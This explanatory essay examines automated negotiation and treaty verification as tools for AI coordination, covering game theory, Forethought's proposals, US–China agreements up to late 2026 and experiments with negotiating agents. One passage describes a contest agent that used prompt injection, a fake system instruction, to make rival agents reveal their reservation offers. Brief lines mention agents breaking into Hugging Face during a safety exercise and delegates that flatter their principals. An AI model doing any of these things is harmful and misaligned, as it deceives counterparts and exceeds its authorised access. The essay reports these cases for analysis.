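# Automated negotiation and treaty verification as tools for coordination on AI between companies and states

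## Why rivals race, and what an agreement would need

The companies and governments that build advanced AI may all prefer a slower, safer course but not take it because each expects the others to keep going. Researchers have proposed automated negotiation and treaty verification as tools for this problem. An automated negotiator is an AI system that looks for terms the parties could accept. Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreement. Both are forms of coordination technology, which covers any tool that helps parties find, check or keep agreements. Whether these tools would help depends on why rivals race.

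### Two developers who would both rather slow down

Two developers, A and B, have about equal standing. Each can slow down, which leaves time to test its systems and fix any problems it finds, or it can race. Racing means developing AI faster than it would if it could trust its rivals to slow down in return. Suppose the outcomes have the following payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B slows | B races |
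|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers race even though neither is reckless and both know every payoff in the table.

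The 4, the payoff for racing alone, is the number most open to dispute. A developer that expects a solo race to end in an accident, or in AI systems that nobody controls, might put it at 2. Slowing is then the best reply to a rival that slows, so A needs only assurance that B has slowed, which verification alone could provide. If the payoff is 4, verification alone is not enough, because A does best by racing even when it is certain that B has slowed. People who agree on every other fact about AI can disagree about which case they are in, and therefore about which tools they need.

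Either a penalty or repetition can get A and B out of the dilemma. A penalty of more than 1 for racing makes slowing the better choice whatever the other developer does. For repetition, suppose the developers face the same choice every few months, and each will race permanently once it catches the other racing. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the round when it cheats (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3, which requires only modest patience. But if a cheat can collect 4 for k rounds before the other developer notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. With three unnoticed rounds, δ must be at least about 0.69, so slow detection can undermine an agreement that prompt detection would sustain. The repetition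 argument also assumes that there are later rounds. If one stretch of racing could settle the contest permanently, the threat of future punishment would be a weak deterrent.

### Why bargains fail

A and B could talk, since a deal would give each of them 3 instead of the 1 they each get from racing. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon studied the same puzzle for states, which sometimes fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. If two states have a similar idea of how a war would end, both gain by settling on those terms at once, because they keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

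His model extends fairly easily to AI. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1, and A would win a race with probability p. Racing reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, through spending and accident risk. A will accept any share above p − a, and B will accept any split that leaves A less than p + b. If p is 0.6 and a and b are both 0.15, every deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 is better for both than racing. The width of that range is a + b, so such a deal always exists if the prize can be divided and neither side likes risk for its own sake. Fearon identified three ways in which rational parties can still fail to reach one.

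Rivals can fail to reach a deal when one has private information and a motive to misstate it. Suppose A has an unreleased model that gives it a 0.6 chance of winning the race, while B, judging from A's public products, thinks the chance is 0.25. B expects 0.60 from a race (0.75 less the cost of 0.15), so it will leave A no more than 0.40, and A wants at least 0.45. The talks fail even though some deals would leave both better off than racing. A can announce that it is further ahead than B believes, but a weaker A would announce the same thing to get a better split, so B has no reason to believe it. The most convincing proof would be to show B the methods behind the lead, but that would give B the lead.

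*Inability to commit* can prevent a deal. In the payoff table, for example, each developer would break a promise to slow down if the other kept its promise. Fearon paid particular attention to shifts in power over time, which matter at least as much for AI. Suppose A is slightly ahead and offers B a share of the profits from a future system if B slows down today. Once A has that system, B may have no way to hold A to its word. B can foresee this, so it turns down the offer, even if A made it in good faith.

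*Indivisible stakes.* Some prizes cannot be divided. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report first published by The Epoch Times, quotes President Donald Trump after a meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November 2026: "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. If he is right, the winner cannot share the prize with the loser. Fearon gave this cause the least weight of the three, because states can usually make side payments or link one dispute to another. Developers can similarly offer revenue shares, a joint laboratory or guaranteed access to a finished model. These divide a commercial prize fairly well, but it is much less clear that they divide a military lead.

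A tool could do four jobs against these obstacles. It could search many issues at once for a package of terms that makes an all-or-nothing stake divisible. It could let the parties share facts safely, so that A can demonstrate its lead without revealing its method. It could check compliance, so that cheating is noticed sooner. Finally, it could bind the parties, so that a party that races after signing loses more than it gains. This is enforcement, which means penalizing a breach or making it impossible, and it requires more than detecting the breach.

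In the table, A and B face only the commitment problem, with no private information and nothing indivisible at stake. They already know which deal they want, so a better negotiator would not help. They can get 3 each only if checking is combined with binding commitments. The case for AI negotiators must therefore rest on the claim that real rivals do not know what deals are available. That is plausible for two governments whose disputes range from chips to critical minerals to Taiwan. It is less plausible for two companies that need to agree on nothing more complicated than a pause.

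### Forethought's programme

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the idea its best-known statement as a programme of work in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The two authors sort the AI applications they consider most useful against existential risk into three clusters: epistemic tools such as forecasting systems, "risk-targeted" tools such as automated safety research, and tools that enable coordination. They divide the coordination cluster further:

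- **Automated negotiation.** Human negotiators often miss the best available outcome, especially when time is short, the parties are many, or nobody can speak openly. AI systems could handle far more discussion and could process private information in confidence.
- **Automated treaty verification and enforcement.** Sometimes everyone would welcome an agreement if they could trust the others to follow it. AI could improve monitoring or serve as an arms inspector that does not leak, and sufficiently robust systems might enforce some provisions themselves.
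- **Structured transparency.** The term covers arrangements that answer an agreed question without exposing the underlying data. One example is AI monitoring that checks whether anyone is building a weapon of mass destruction, without the loss of privacy that surveillance normally brings.

Verification and enforcement are separate problems for A and B, although the grouping puts them under one heading. A tool that solved only verification would leave A and B racing.

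The most distinctive claim in Forethought's programme is that people can often speed up a helpful application on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability tends to require agreement among everyone who might develop it. They can collect training data for the task, write a benchmark that grades negotiators and so gives developers a target, or build scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out a job. They can also persuade those who control computing resources to devote some to the application, and remove barriers to adoption such as a poor interface or a brand that people don't trust. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect gains of only weeks or months for tools that the market already wants, but many months or even years for neglected ones. They think small gains could still matter if they bring a remedy before the danger it addresses. They also think perhaps 30% of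 the people who work on existential risk should focus on this now.

These figures are judgements that are not based on any trial. The claim about consent is true of building a tool but mostly false of using one between rivals, because they have to agree to adopt it. An inspector can examine only the facilities that someone opens to it. A mediator, meaning a neutral system that hears all parties in confidence and proposes deals, is useless unless both sides accept it as neutral. Early work is still useful because a tested tool gives wary governments something definite to accept or refuse, but faster development alone gives them only the option of using it.

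*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published by Forethought in 2026, describes six technologies. Fast facilitation helps a group find where it agrees. Automated negotiation gives each party a delegate, an AI system that negotiates for it. Cheap AI arbitration settles disputes, and background networking introduces people who have reason to deal with each other. Structured transparency lets citizens hold institutions to account, and confidential monitoring and verification uses AI intermediaries that cannot disclose what they see. Two other technologies support these six: better ways for delegates to learn what the parties they represent want, and "charter tech", which helps people foresee the effects of governance rules. Forethought lists the six roughly in order of how achievable it thinks they are today, and confidential monitoring, which a slowdown between rivals would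 need most, comes last. Forethought also concedes that automated negotiation does not yet have the security required for high-stakes use.

The sketches are also warier than the 2025 proposal, which already warned that coordination tools could help small cliques hold power, and that commitment tools in particular could lead to extortion or to locking in choices too early. By 2026 Forethought called speeding up such tools in general "somewhat fraught", because the same confidential channels that help companies agree on caution would also help them collude against the public, or help a small group plan a coup. It favours picking out the safer parts of the design space, but says it is not yet confident which parts those are.

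### What an agreement could count

A promise to slow down has to be based on something that outsiders can measure. Ideas and code are easy to copy and leave little trace, so most proposals focus on computing power, or compute. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200, is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. A data centre is a building or campus that holds thousands of these chips, along with their power supply, cooling, and the fast network that lets them work on one problem.

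Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. A current high-end chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in AI work. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real jobs keep chips busy for only part of the time, so at 40% of full speed the total is nearer 3.5 × 10²⁵. An agreement could cap this total for a single job, the number of chips in one place, or the speed at which the chips can work together.

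It also matters whether the chips are used for training or inference. Training creates or improves a model by changing its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. By a common rule of thumb for standard models, training on one token (a fragment of text about the length of a short word) takes six FLOP for each parameter, and inference takes two. A limit on training alone would be far easier for companies to accept than switching off the data centre, because they could keep serving their existing customers. But the same chips can do both jobs, and it is rarely possible to tell from outside the building which one they are doing.

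A chip's user doesn't have to own it or be in the same country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A count of the chips inside a country would miss the compute it rents abroad.

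### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have taken some first steps, nearly all of which involve sharing information. After Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which differ little except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

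The channel had still not opened in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The delay may be partly due to how much the two governments must set up first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. His example of a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Such a breach had already happened in the United States, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

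The November statement on testing used weaker language. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States "expect[ed]" to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This was one side's expectation, and no text binds either government to it.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI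 under human control, but does not mention military decisions. A narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalled. The new understanding is much broader and correspondingly vaguer, and it currently has no provision for verification or enforcement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major.

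Neither government has accepted a slowdown. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and said of the wider race, "We must stay ahead." Frudd writes that Trump told reporters he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the curbs broke understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, but also extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other critical minerals.

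Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship could bear. According to VOA, he said that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If each government holds to its own view of the odds, they are in the same position as A and B, whose estimates of p conflict, and neither will offer a deal even though one may exist. Reports up to the end of November record no further step on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

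## How automated negotiation is meant to find a deal

If two rival developers, or the US and China, negotiated a slowdown, they would have to agree at the same time on how fast training may grow, what each side discloses, who inspects, how long the deal lasts, and what each gets in exchange. Forethought's sketches include a fairly detailed design for automating the search for such a deal, as well as facilitation and arbitration, two related tasks that are easily confused with it.

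In a negotiation, each delegate works for one party, its principal, while the mediator works for all of them. A facilitator also works for everyone, but it helps a group find out what its members think rather than brokering a deal between opposed interests. Forethought's version interviews 3 to 300 people separately, maps where they agree and disagree, and revises a draft statement until it has the broadest support it can get. A government might use a facilitator to help its ministries agree on a position before it briefs a delegate. An arbitrator comes in after the deal, if the parties dispute what it requires or whether someone has broken it.

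### From a principal's wishes to a proposal

The delegate first works out what its principal wants. It reads the background documents and asks about the points where it is least certain. Few officials could say what a six-month delay is worth to them, so it is probably more useful to ask them to compare options, such as whether they would accept a lower cap on training compute if the other side opened two more data centres to inspectors. After enough answers, the delegate can score packages of terms that its principal has never seen.

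The delegate then models what the other side probably wants, what that side would do without a deal, and which offers are likely to work. When an important issue comes up and the delegate isn't confident that it can predict its principal's view, it asks. Somebody has to decide how important an issue must be before the delegate asks. If the threshold is too low, the officials end up doing the negotiating themselves, and if it is too high, the delegate may concede something that nobody would have approved.

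Each delegate reports its scores in confidence, and only to the mediator, which a trusted third party might run. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests cryptographically secure software with code that anyone can read. The mediator then searches for packages that every side would rate highly. Ten issues with five possible settings each allow nearly ten million packages. Software can score them all quickly, but a team of diplomats could not compare that many. Forethought expects such systems to find complicated bargains "in minutes".

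The mediator presents its best candidate deals to the delegates. Each delegate takes them back to its principal, along with an analysis of the trade-offs and of why better terms would be hard to get. The principal can accept, refuse, or correct the delegate's understanding of what the principal wants and have the systems search again.

### Where the gains come from

Suppose developers A and B disagree about two things. A wants a tight limit on the pace of training, and B wants a loose one. A also wants both sides to disclose detailed records of their largest training runs, while B would rather disclose little. A gives the pace limit a weight of 7 and disclosure a weight of 3, so it scores 10 if it gets its way on both. B gives the pace limit 3 and disclosure 7. Without a deal, each scores 0.

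If the negotiators take the issues one at a time and settle each halfway, A gets half of 7 plus half of 3, which is 5, and so does B. If A gets its way on pace and B gets its way on disclosure, each gets 7. Each side's extra 2 points come entirely from the difference in priorities. Human negotiators often make trades like this, but they can miss them, partly because a party that admits it cares little about an issue can no longer demand much in return for conceding it.

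A mediator that finds many possible deals needs a rule for choosing among them. The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get with no deal:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u is a party's score under the deal and d is its score without one. Splitting both issues gives 5 × 5 = 25, and trading them gives 7 × 7 = 49, the highest product available. The rule also gives more to a party with a strong fallback. If A would score 6 with no deal, the rule gives A its full way on pace and a third of its way on disclosure, so A scores 8 and B scores about 4.7. A developer that is well ahead in a race has this kind of fallback, and B may reasonably doubt that a rule which gives A more for being ahead is neutral.

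The rule also gives both parties a reason to lie. Suppose the fallbacks are 0 again, and A tells the mediator that its weights are 4 for pace and 6 for disclosure. The mediator then gives A everything it wants on pace and a sixth of what it wants on disclosure. A scores 7.5 by its true weights, and B's score falls to about 5.8. But if B also lies, reporting 6 for pace and 4 for disclosure, the mediator gives each party its way on the issue it cares about less. Each then scores 3, which is less than the 5 each would have scored by splitting both issues evenly without a mediator.

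### What private information costs

A better rule would reduce this problem, but in general no rule removes it. Suppose B wants A to postpone a training run and would give something valuable in return. Postponing costs A an amount c and is worth v to B. Each knows only its own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Whenever v is greater than c, a price between the two would leave both better off.

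Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions any bargaining procedure will sometimes fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both sides. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller with independent private values, spread continuously over ranges that overlap. It assumes that each side can walk away if it expects to lose, that each acts in its own interest, and that no outsider pays a subsidy.

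The reason is that each party must have an incentive to be honest. If a procedure offers good terms to a B with value v, every B with a higher value could claim to have v and get the same terms. In the uniform case, allowing for this means that B's value counts as 2v − 1 instead of v. A is tempted to exaggerate its cost, so that cost counts as 2c instead of c. The procedure can work without outside money only if 2v − 1 − 2c averages at least zero over the deals that go ahead, which means that the gap v − c must average at least 1/2.

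If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the average gap between B's value and A's cost would be only 1/3. A workable procedure therefore has to exclude the deals with the smallest gaps. If it allows only deals with a gap of at least t, the average gap is t + (1 − t)/3, which reaches the required 1/2 when t = 1/4. The best possible procedure therefore makes a deal only when the gap is at least 1/4. That happens with probability 9/32, and the average gain is then 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64. Making every worthwhile deal would yield 1/6, so the best procedure achieves 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain.

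In this model, the 16% loss comes from the failure of about 44% of the worthwhile deals, which are the less valuable ones. The model assumes that the only loss from a failed deal is the gain the parties would have shared. If a failed deal also exposes everyone else to a race, the number of failures matters too.

Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a game in which each side submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if B's offer is above A's demand. In equilibrium, A demands 2c/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2v/3 + 1/12, where c is A's cost and v is B's value. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, A demands about 0.52 and B offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have given them 0.2 to share. Still, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary bargaining game has an equilibrium with higher expected gains in the uniform case.

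### Why confidentiality is not enough

A machine that never leaked what A and B told it would not get around the theorem, which already allows for a perfectly confidential mediator. The proof relies on the revelation principle: for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is an equivalent procedure in which each side privately reports its value to a coordinator, who then does what the parties would have done in the original game. The 84% is the most that any such coordinator can achieve.

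Confidentiality removes the fear that a rival will learn a party's position, but the party's report still affects the price, so the party shades it in its own favour. In the uniform case, even the ideal mediator has to let the deal between 0.4 and 0.6 fail, although both reports are honest and show that both sides would gain. If it allowed such deals, A and B would expect that and stop reporting honestly. A mediator trained simply to maximise the number of agreements would probably allow them.

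Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. It hopes for a design in which lying is rarely worthwhile, doesn't help much, or is worthwhile only in circumstances that are hard to identify. The last hope looks fragile, because a capable delegate would be well suited to identifying those circumstances. Publishing the mediator's code would help people trust it, but it would also let each delegate test thousands of false reports on a copy.

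A mediator could still make a large difference, because real negotiations can fall far short of the theoretical best. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any independent distributions of value and cost, the best procedure captures at least half of the possible gains, and that in some cases it can't do better than half. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) shows that the same guarantee holds in markets with many buyers and sellers. It also shows that the worst case improves to about 72% for a broad class of distributions of the buyer's value, including the uniform distribution. These figures assume that the designer knows how likely each value is. Nobody knows these probabilities for what a pause is worth to the Chinese government, and the best procedures tend to be sensitive to errors in them.

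The theorem doesn't apply to some negotiations because its conditions don't hold. If everyone knows that A loses at most 0.4 by postponing and B gains at least 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 always works and neither side gains by lying. A widely shared belief that racing is very dangerous could have this effect, although the parties would then have less need of a clever mediator. Several results collected in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* show that the losses also shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but only a handful of companies and governments could slow frontier AI development.

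Adding issues can also help, depending on who owns what. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) analyzes two parties bargaining over two assets, with payments allowed. When the assets are worth more together and each party owns one, full efficiency is sometimes possible, because each side may value completing the pair more than the other values keeping its half. When one party owns both, full efficiency is impossible. The pattern is reversed for assets that partly replace each other. A country with spare chips and a country with spare electricity might therefore find it easier to negotiate than if one of them had both.

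Figueroa and Skreta contrast their result with earlier work that gets close to full efficiency by linking a large number of independent decisions. Roughly, a party that has to rank a hundred questions cannot plausibly call them all vital, and a mediator can limit how many it calls vital to a realistic number. AI systems could handle a hundred linked questions far more easily than people. But the method needs many decisions of broadly similar weight, and in a slowdown one decision would probably outweigh the rest.

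An outside subsidy could also allow every worthwhile deal to go through, but in the uniform case it would have to average at least 1/6, which is as much as all the deals are expected to be worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that a broker who controls the only channel for trade and maximizes its profit arranges a deal only when the gap is at least 1/2. This captures half of the possible gains, compared with 84% for a mediator that takes nothing. A mediator for AI agreements should therefore have public or philanthropic funding, or at least fees that don't depend on what it can extract from each deal.

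### Whether better terms would slow a race

Forethought suggests that automated negotiation could help laboratories and nations "find and commit to mutually desirable alternatives to racing". Of these two tasks, a negotiator can do the finding. Suppose a mediator finds side concessions, such as access to chips for one developer and to data for the other, worth an extra 0.5 to each for as long as their deal lasts. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, slowing together is then worth 3.5 to each instead of 3. But a developer that cheats keeps the concessions until its rival notices, so it gets 4.5 instead of 4. Cheating still gains it 1, so both developers still race if they play only once.

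If the developers play repeatedly, the concessions make the deal slightly easier to sustain, because a cheat has more to lose. The weight that each developer must place on the next round falls from 0.33 to about 0.29. If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the required weight is about 0.69 without the concessions and 0.66 with them, so catching cheats promptly does far more to sustain the deal than improving its terms.

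Automated negotiators would be more useful where the parties broadly trust each other to comply but can't settle the details. The US–China channel for AI incidents may be one example, since the two governments still have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. An automated mediator could test hundreds of possible thresholds against what each side privately fears having to disclose. It could do much less to help rivals who disagree over who would win a race. If A claims a 60% chance of winning and B puts A's chance at 25%, A's claim alone gives the mediator no better evidence than B already has. The mediator would also have to act as a kind of inspector, examining evidence that A cannot easily fake.

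### Disputes after the deal

Suppose B runs a large computing job and calls it inference, but A says it was training. Even with good records, they may disagree about what the agreement meant. Lawyers and panels are slow and expensive, and the prospect of paying for them can deter parties from making a deal. Forethought's design for AI arbitration is meant to make such disputes cheap to resolve.

Before any dispute arises, the arbitrator extracts the key terms from the contract, asks both parties to confirm its reading, and suggests clearer wording for vague clauses. When a dispute arises, it collects documents and logs, interviews each side, and lets both submit more evidence. It then considers the case from several standpoints, including legal precedent and each party's view, and where reasonable people would differ, it simulates a debate. It gives detailed reasons for its ruling. Money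 in escrow could change hands automatically, and a party would pay a small extra penalty if the system judged its evidence very likely to be fraudulent. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for a review by human auditors, and could go to court as a last resort.

Forethought thinks current models can do basic versions of most of this, but lack the judgement needed for high stakes. It also says that AI systems don't yet know how to deal with conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world. This is a serious gap for AI agreements, since the dispute between A and B is about that kind of evidence. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside ordinary arbitration, with only the human ruling counting, which seems a sensible way to find out how often the two differ. Companies could start on this now. Governments would find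 the later stages harder to copy, because states generally appear before an international court only if they have consented.

### Loyalty, access and authority

A delegate is only useful if it pursues what its principal actually wants. Forethought regards ensuring this as an unsolved problem, and gives the example of a system that pleases its principal in the short term instead of serving its deeper interests. In a negotiation, such a delegate might bring back a deal that looks very good but has drawbacks buried in the annexes. A government is also difficult to represent, because its trade ministry and its armed forces may give the delegate opposite answers about what it wants. The company that trained the delegate may also have a stake in the outcome. China, for example, seems unlikely to use a delegate built on an American AI company's model to negotiate limits on such companies.

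If each side uses its own model, one delegate will probably be stronger. Forethought warns that negotiation systems that need a lot of computing power could favour wealthy users, and that diplomats will probably adopt them later than businesses. In the two-issue example, suppose only A's delegate is good enough to find the profitable lie about A's weights. A then gets 7.5 and B gets about 5.8, still more than the 5 B would get from splitting each issue. But B can't tell how much it has given away, and a government that suspects it is outmatched may prefer to stay out of automated negotiation. Giving both sides the same model would make the delegates about equally strong, but each side would then have to trust whoever made it.

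The mediator's server would also be a security risk, because it would hold the worst terms that each side would accept. A rival who stole them would know exactly how little to offer. Putting the server in a neutral country only partly solves this, since the suppliers of its chips and software could still tamper with them. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the machine's operator, might eventually make such a server safe enough for high-stakes talks.

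Finally, an AI delegate could negotiate and draft a treaty but would have no authority to conclude it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state's consent to a treaty has to come from a person who holds an office such as head of state or foreign minister, or who carries a document granting the power to sign. If someone without that authority concludes a treaty, it has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. Many treaties also need approval at home, which in the United States means a vote of two-thirds of the senators present, although presidents often use executive agreements instead.

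Companies face nearly the opposite risk: a delegate that is able to accept offers could commit them to a deal they haven't approved. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, two automated systems can form a contract even if no human at either firm reviewed what they did. In Forethought's last step, the delegate brings a proposal back for its principal to decide on. This guards against accidental contracts, as long as the company also tells the other side that nothing its delegate says is binding until a named officer signs.

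## What negotiating and mediating systems have done in experiments

Most tests of automated negotiation have studied delegates, usually bargaining over goods, rents or salaries. The largest was an international competition that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran in February 2025 and reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Each entrant wrote a prompt, or standing instructions, for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. In the three cases, which Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, a landlord and a tenant negotiated a rental contract, and a recruiter and a candidate discussed terms of employment. An early draft of the study covered 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than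 180,000.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents earned more points when they got a deal, but created less value together with their counterparts. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives two examples. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, claimed little because other agents kept walking away. "Therapist 2.0", whose prompt told it to build rapport and then extract as much value as it could, did well at both.

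These are correlations, and someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a more careful one. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. A developer far ahead of its rivals could have that advantage over them, and might be able to use a ruthless delegate without driving them away.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

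The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", cheated by using prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the model reading it treats them as instructions. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, with a promise that the answers "will not be visible to me". Then it pressed for the final offer. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with, so it did not win the overall prize, but they had already revealed their limits. Its creator reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

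In talks on a slowdown, this trick would reveal the worst terms a government would accept. Developers may have since blocked this message, but the weakness is hard to remove because a language model receives its principal's instructions and its opponent's messages as the same kind of text. If delegates reported only to a mediator, as in Forethought's design, an attacker would target the mediator instead.

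### How agents compare with trained people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against MBA students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60% of the available gain and the students 40%, over 68 completed deals. GPT-5 always played the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role. In the other case, a job offer with seven issues to negotiate, some students played each role, and they had just been coached on this kind of bargain. The students took 54% of the gain over 40 deals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

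The same researchers measured how much value two negotiators could create together. In another job case, 23 pairs of students scored an average of 0.874 on a normalised measure of joint gain, while pairs of GPT-5 agents scored 0.960. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents scored 0.800, significantly worse than the students. The Claude pairs scored 0.903 with added software that made each agent track the other side's likely preferences and plan every round. This software generally helped weaker models much more than the strongest.

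The best agents achieved higher joint gains than trained students, and joint gain matters more for coordination than the haggling result. But each agent was negotiating with a copy of itself, which may have made the other side easier to understand. Rival governments would probably use different models.

Language models also seem to be cautious bargainers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multiplayer games. The people and the language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, but the language models traded more conservatively. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, though other players often rejected them. Caution may be worth more than a larger share when rivals are deciding whether to race, because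 a rejected offer could do more harm there than in a market.

### When one side has the better agent

A delegate's strength affects how the gains are divided. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models trade electronics, vehicles and houses with each other. Compared with a baseline in which two copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 negotiated, the much older GPT-3.5 received about 14% less for the same goods when it replaced the seller and paid about 2% more when it replaced the buyer. Throughout the study, the choice of seller's agent mattered more than the choice of buyer's agent.

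GPT-3.5 was already out of date, so that comparison was unusually uneven. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared two models from the same generation and used real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted it to bargain. Each had a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated in a workplace chat channel without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

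Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the mean price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the seller's agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku.

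Employees represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A government with a weaker agent might not notice either, because it would have nothing like Anthropic's parallel runs to compare its deal with. It would, however, study a treaty much more closely than an employee studies the sale of a bike.

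Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices in Project Deal, after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. This can be reconciled with the 2025 competition, where all entrants used the same model and only their prompts could set them apart. In Project Deal, the models differed and the instructions came from an interview of less than ten minutes. A weaker party probably can't make up for a worse model just by instructing it to bargain aggressively.

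### Budgets, lies and too many options

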